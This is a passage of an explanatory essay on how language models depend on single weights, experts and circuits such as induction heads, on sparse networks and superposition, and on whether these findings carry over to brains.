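Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that a much smaller change can do far more damage. When they set one particular weight among the nearly 7 billion in Llama-7B to zero, the model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent, and it produced gibberish. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" as the next word with a probability of 81 per cent. Without the weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Deleting 7,000 other large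 weights, some of them larger than this one, lowered the average score by less than a point.

Later work found the same kind of weakness in many models, though not always in a single weight. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models by deleting weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Deleting the largest weights in five other models had no effect. This is weak evidence that those models lack super weights, because Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight.

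Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, used a better search that added noise to a model's input, ranked its units by how much their activity changed, and silenced the highest-ranked ones together. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, silencing between 3 and 45 units was enough to wreck the model's predictions. These models included close relatives of three in which Subramanian and colleagues had seen no effect.

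The table gives examples of deletions in larger models. DeepSeek-R1 contains thousands of alternative sub-networks called experts, and uses only a few for each token (a word or part of a word). In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed ten experts that produced extreme values, then ten chosen at random. The tests differ between models, so only scores for the same model are comparable.

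| Model | Part removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 super weight | 70.1% | 35.1% |
| Llama-7B | 7,000 other large weights | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 chosen experts of 15,677 | 75.6% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 random experts | 75.6% | 75.5% |

Silencing units one at a time can miss this weakness. Qin and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. In a model with a billion parameters, silencing any three of four critical units raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million.

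The super weight creates one enormous value in the running signal that persists through nearly all the later layers. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored this value, the model regained about two fifths of the lost accuracy. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that such values work like built-in constants, since they hardly vary with the text. A weight that helps supply a constant for the whole network can, like a computer's power supply, be essential to every task without storing knowledge about any of the tasks.

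Language models can work without these extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models that rescaled signals in different ways between layers. In one, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 92, and the model predicted text as well as the standard version. If super weights matter mainly because of such values, this model should be less fragile, but testing that would require deleting its weights too. Damaged models can also recover. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting OLMo-1B's super weight and training a small patch that recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance by a different route, which is an example of degeneracy.

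### Swapping two units

A network of two hidden units is enough to show what the exchange test means here. Suppose that for some input, unit A has an activity of 2 and unit B has an activity of 1, and the network's output is

3 × A − 1 × B = 5

If A and B swap places and keep all their connections, the output is still 5. If they swap only their outgoing connections, the output becomes 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1.

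A layer of ten hidden units therefore has 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same thing. Units in a layer usually follow the same rule, so they differ only in their weights. They pass the exchange test automatically, since two units that swap all their connections also swap roles. In a brain, the swap might matter, because one neuron may respond faster than another. Shuffling all the weights in a trained layer, however, would preserve their statistics but erase almost everything the layer had learned.

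Units can have similar roles in different networks even though their positions are arbitrary. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that some selective units have close counterparts in separately trained networks. Larger networks have more of these units, but the units make up a smaller share of the total.

### A circuit that copies

The best-known circuit in language models contains an induction head, which is a type of attention head. Attention heads let a model use information from earlier in the text. For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every position so far and passes on a weighted sum of the information there.

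Suppose "Mira Novak" appears in a text and "Mira" appears again later. In an earlier layer, one head adds a record of the previous token to each token's signal, so the signal at "Novak" records that it followed "Mira". At the second "Mira", the induction head gives most of its weight to positions whose record matches the current token. This leads it to copy "Novak", which makes the model more likely to predict "Novak" next. The circuit needs both heads, in that order, and works for names that were not in the model's training data.

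*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test for induction heads in which researchers give a model the same sequence of tokens twice. During the second copy, they measure how much of its attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads in eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

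*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial sequences that they could learn to predict only from the prompt. With their induction heads deleted, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect.

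But other parts of the network matter too. In the smallest model that *Reading Without a Reader* tested, silencing the ordinary units in the same layer harmed copying more than silencing the best induction head. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that a mostly separate set of heads matters more than induction heads when a model has to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

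### Networks with few connections

Circuits in ordinary models are hard to trace because nearly every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most connections from language models by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

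The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest set of parts that could do each task. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit was active for any quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the second unit's signal to the end of the text. This circuit had only 12 parts and nine connections.

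Gao and colleagues found that a circuit was sufficient for its task, because the model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuit was also necessary, because performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

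A specific circuit can still use a statistical code. Another circuit decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Suppose it chooses two when the average is above 0.15. In ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the circuit wrongly chooses one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, and found it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

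The sparse models that contain these compact circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and for a given total size, sparser models predict code less well. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them understandable. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. The training method forced the models to use few connections, so their circuits are weak evidence that ordinary models contain equally compact ones.

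### More features than units

Ordinary models seem to share units among tasks through superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines this as a layer of n units representing many more than n features. A feature is something like "this text is in French". Each feature corresponds to a pattern of activity across the units, which can also be described as a direction in a space with one axis for each unit.

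Two units can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each unit's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0 identifies it. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same threshold still gives the right answer. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at a time.

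A network with more units can represent many more features. Two random directions among 4,096 units typically overlap by only about 1.6 per cent. If 100 other features are present, their overlaps add up to a typical error of about 0.16 in a reading that should be 0 or 1. This error behaves like noise, although the network's computation is exact. In a simple model of superposition, doubling the number of units halves the overall error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this rule changes if some features are much more common than others.

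Superposition helps explain how a network can tolerate small changes but still depend on its wiring. If a feature is spread evenly over 4,096 units, deleting a tenth of them at random lowers the feature's reading from 1 to about 0.9. Swapping the outgoing connections of two units hardly changes the reading, but shuffling the connections of all the units would erase it. No unit has a separate function, but each connection needs roughly the right weight, as in Cowan and Winograd's error-correcting networks.

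### Whether this carries over to brains

A network of similar units with random starting weights can develop specific circuits as training adjusts the weights to the statistics of a large body of text. This removes one reason to expect brains to lack such circuits, since a genome would not have to specify each connection. But language models run on exact hardware, and brains differ from them in noise, learning and energy use.

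Noise makes it unlikely that brains have a close equivalent of the super weight. If a synapse failed half the time, a brain that relied on it alone would break down just as often. A brain that learns with such synapses would have to spread essential functions over many of them, as networks trained with dropout do. It could still contain something like an induction head, but each part would probably be a group of neurons, as in von Neumann's bundles.

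The rounding results apply more easily to brains. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that synapses in a rat's hippocampus have about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits, based on their sizes. Language models often work well with weights rounded to that precision. Unlike a rounded weight, though, a synapse's effect varies from spike to spike.

Nobody has shown that brains can adjust their connections during learning as exactly as backpropagation adjusts a network's weights. A brain's synapses also keep changing, unlike a language model's weights, which usually stay fixed after training. A circuit that needs thousands of finely matched connections may therefore be easy to train in a computer but hard for a brain to learn and maintain.

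Limits on energy and space may favor smaller circuits in brains. Sparse models are inefficient partly because chips are much better at multiplying full tables of numbers than at skipping zeros, but a brain uses no energy or space for a connection it does not have. A neuron with 10,000 synapses can receive input from at most about one in nine million of the brain's neurons, which makes a brain far sparser by that measure than Gao and colleagues' models. Yet 10,000 inputs are far more than most units in those models have, and enough for a neuron to take part in many functions at once. Sparse wiring alone therefore does not imply that brain circuits are as compact as the model circuit that closes quotation marks.
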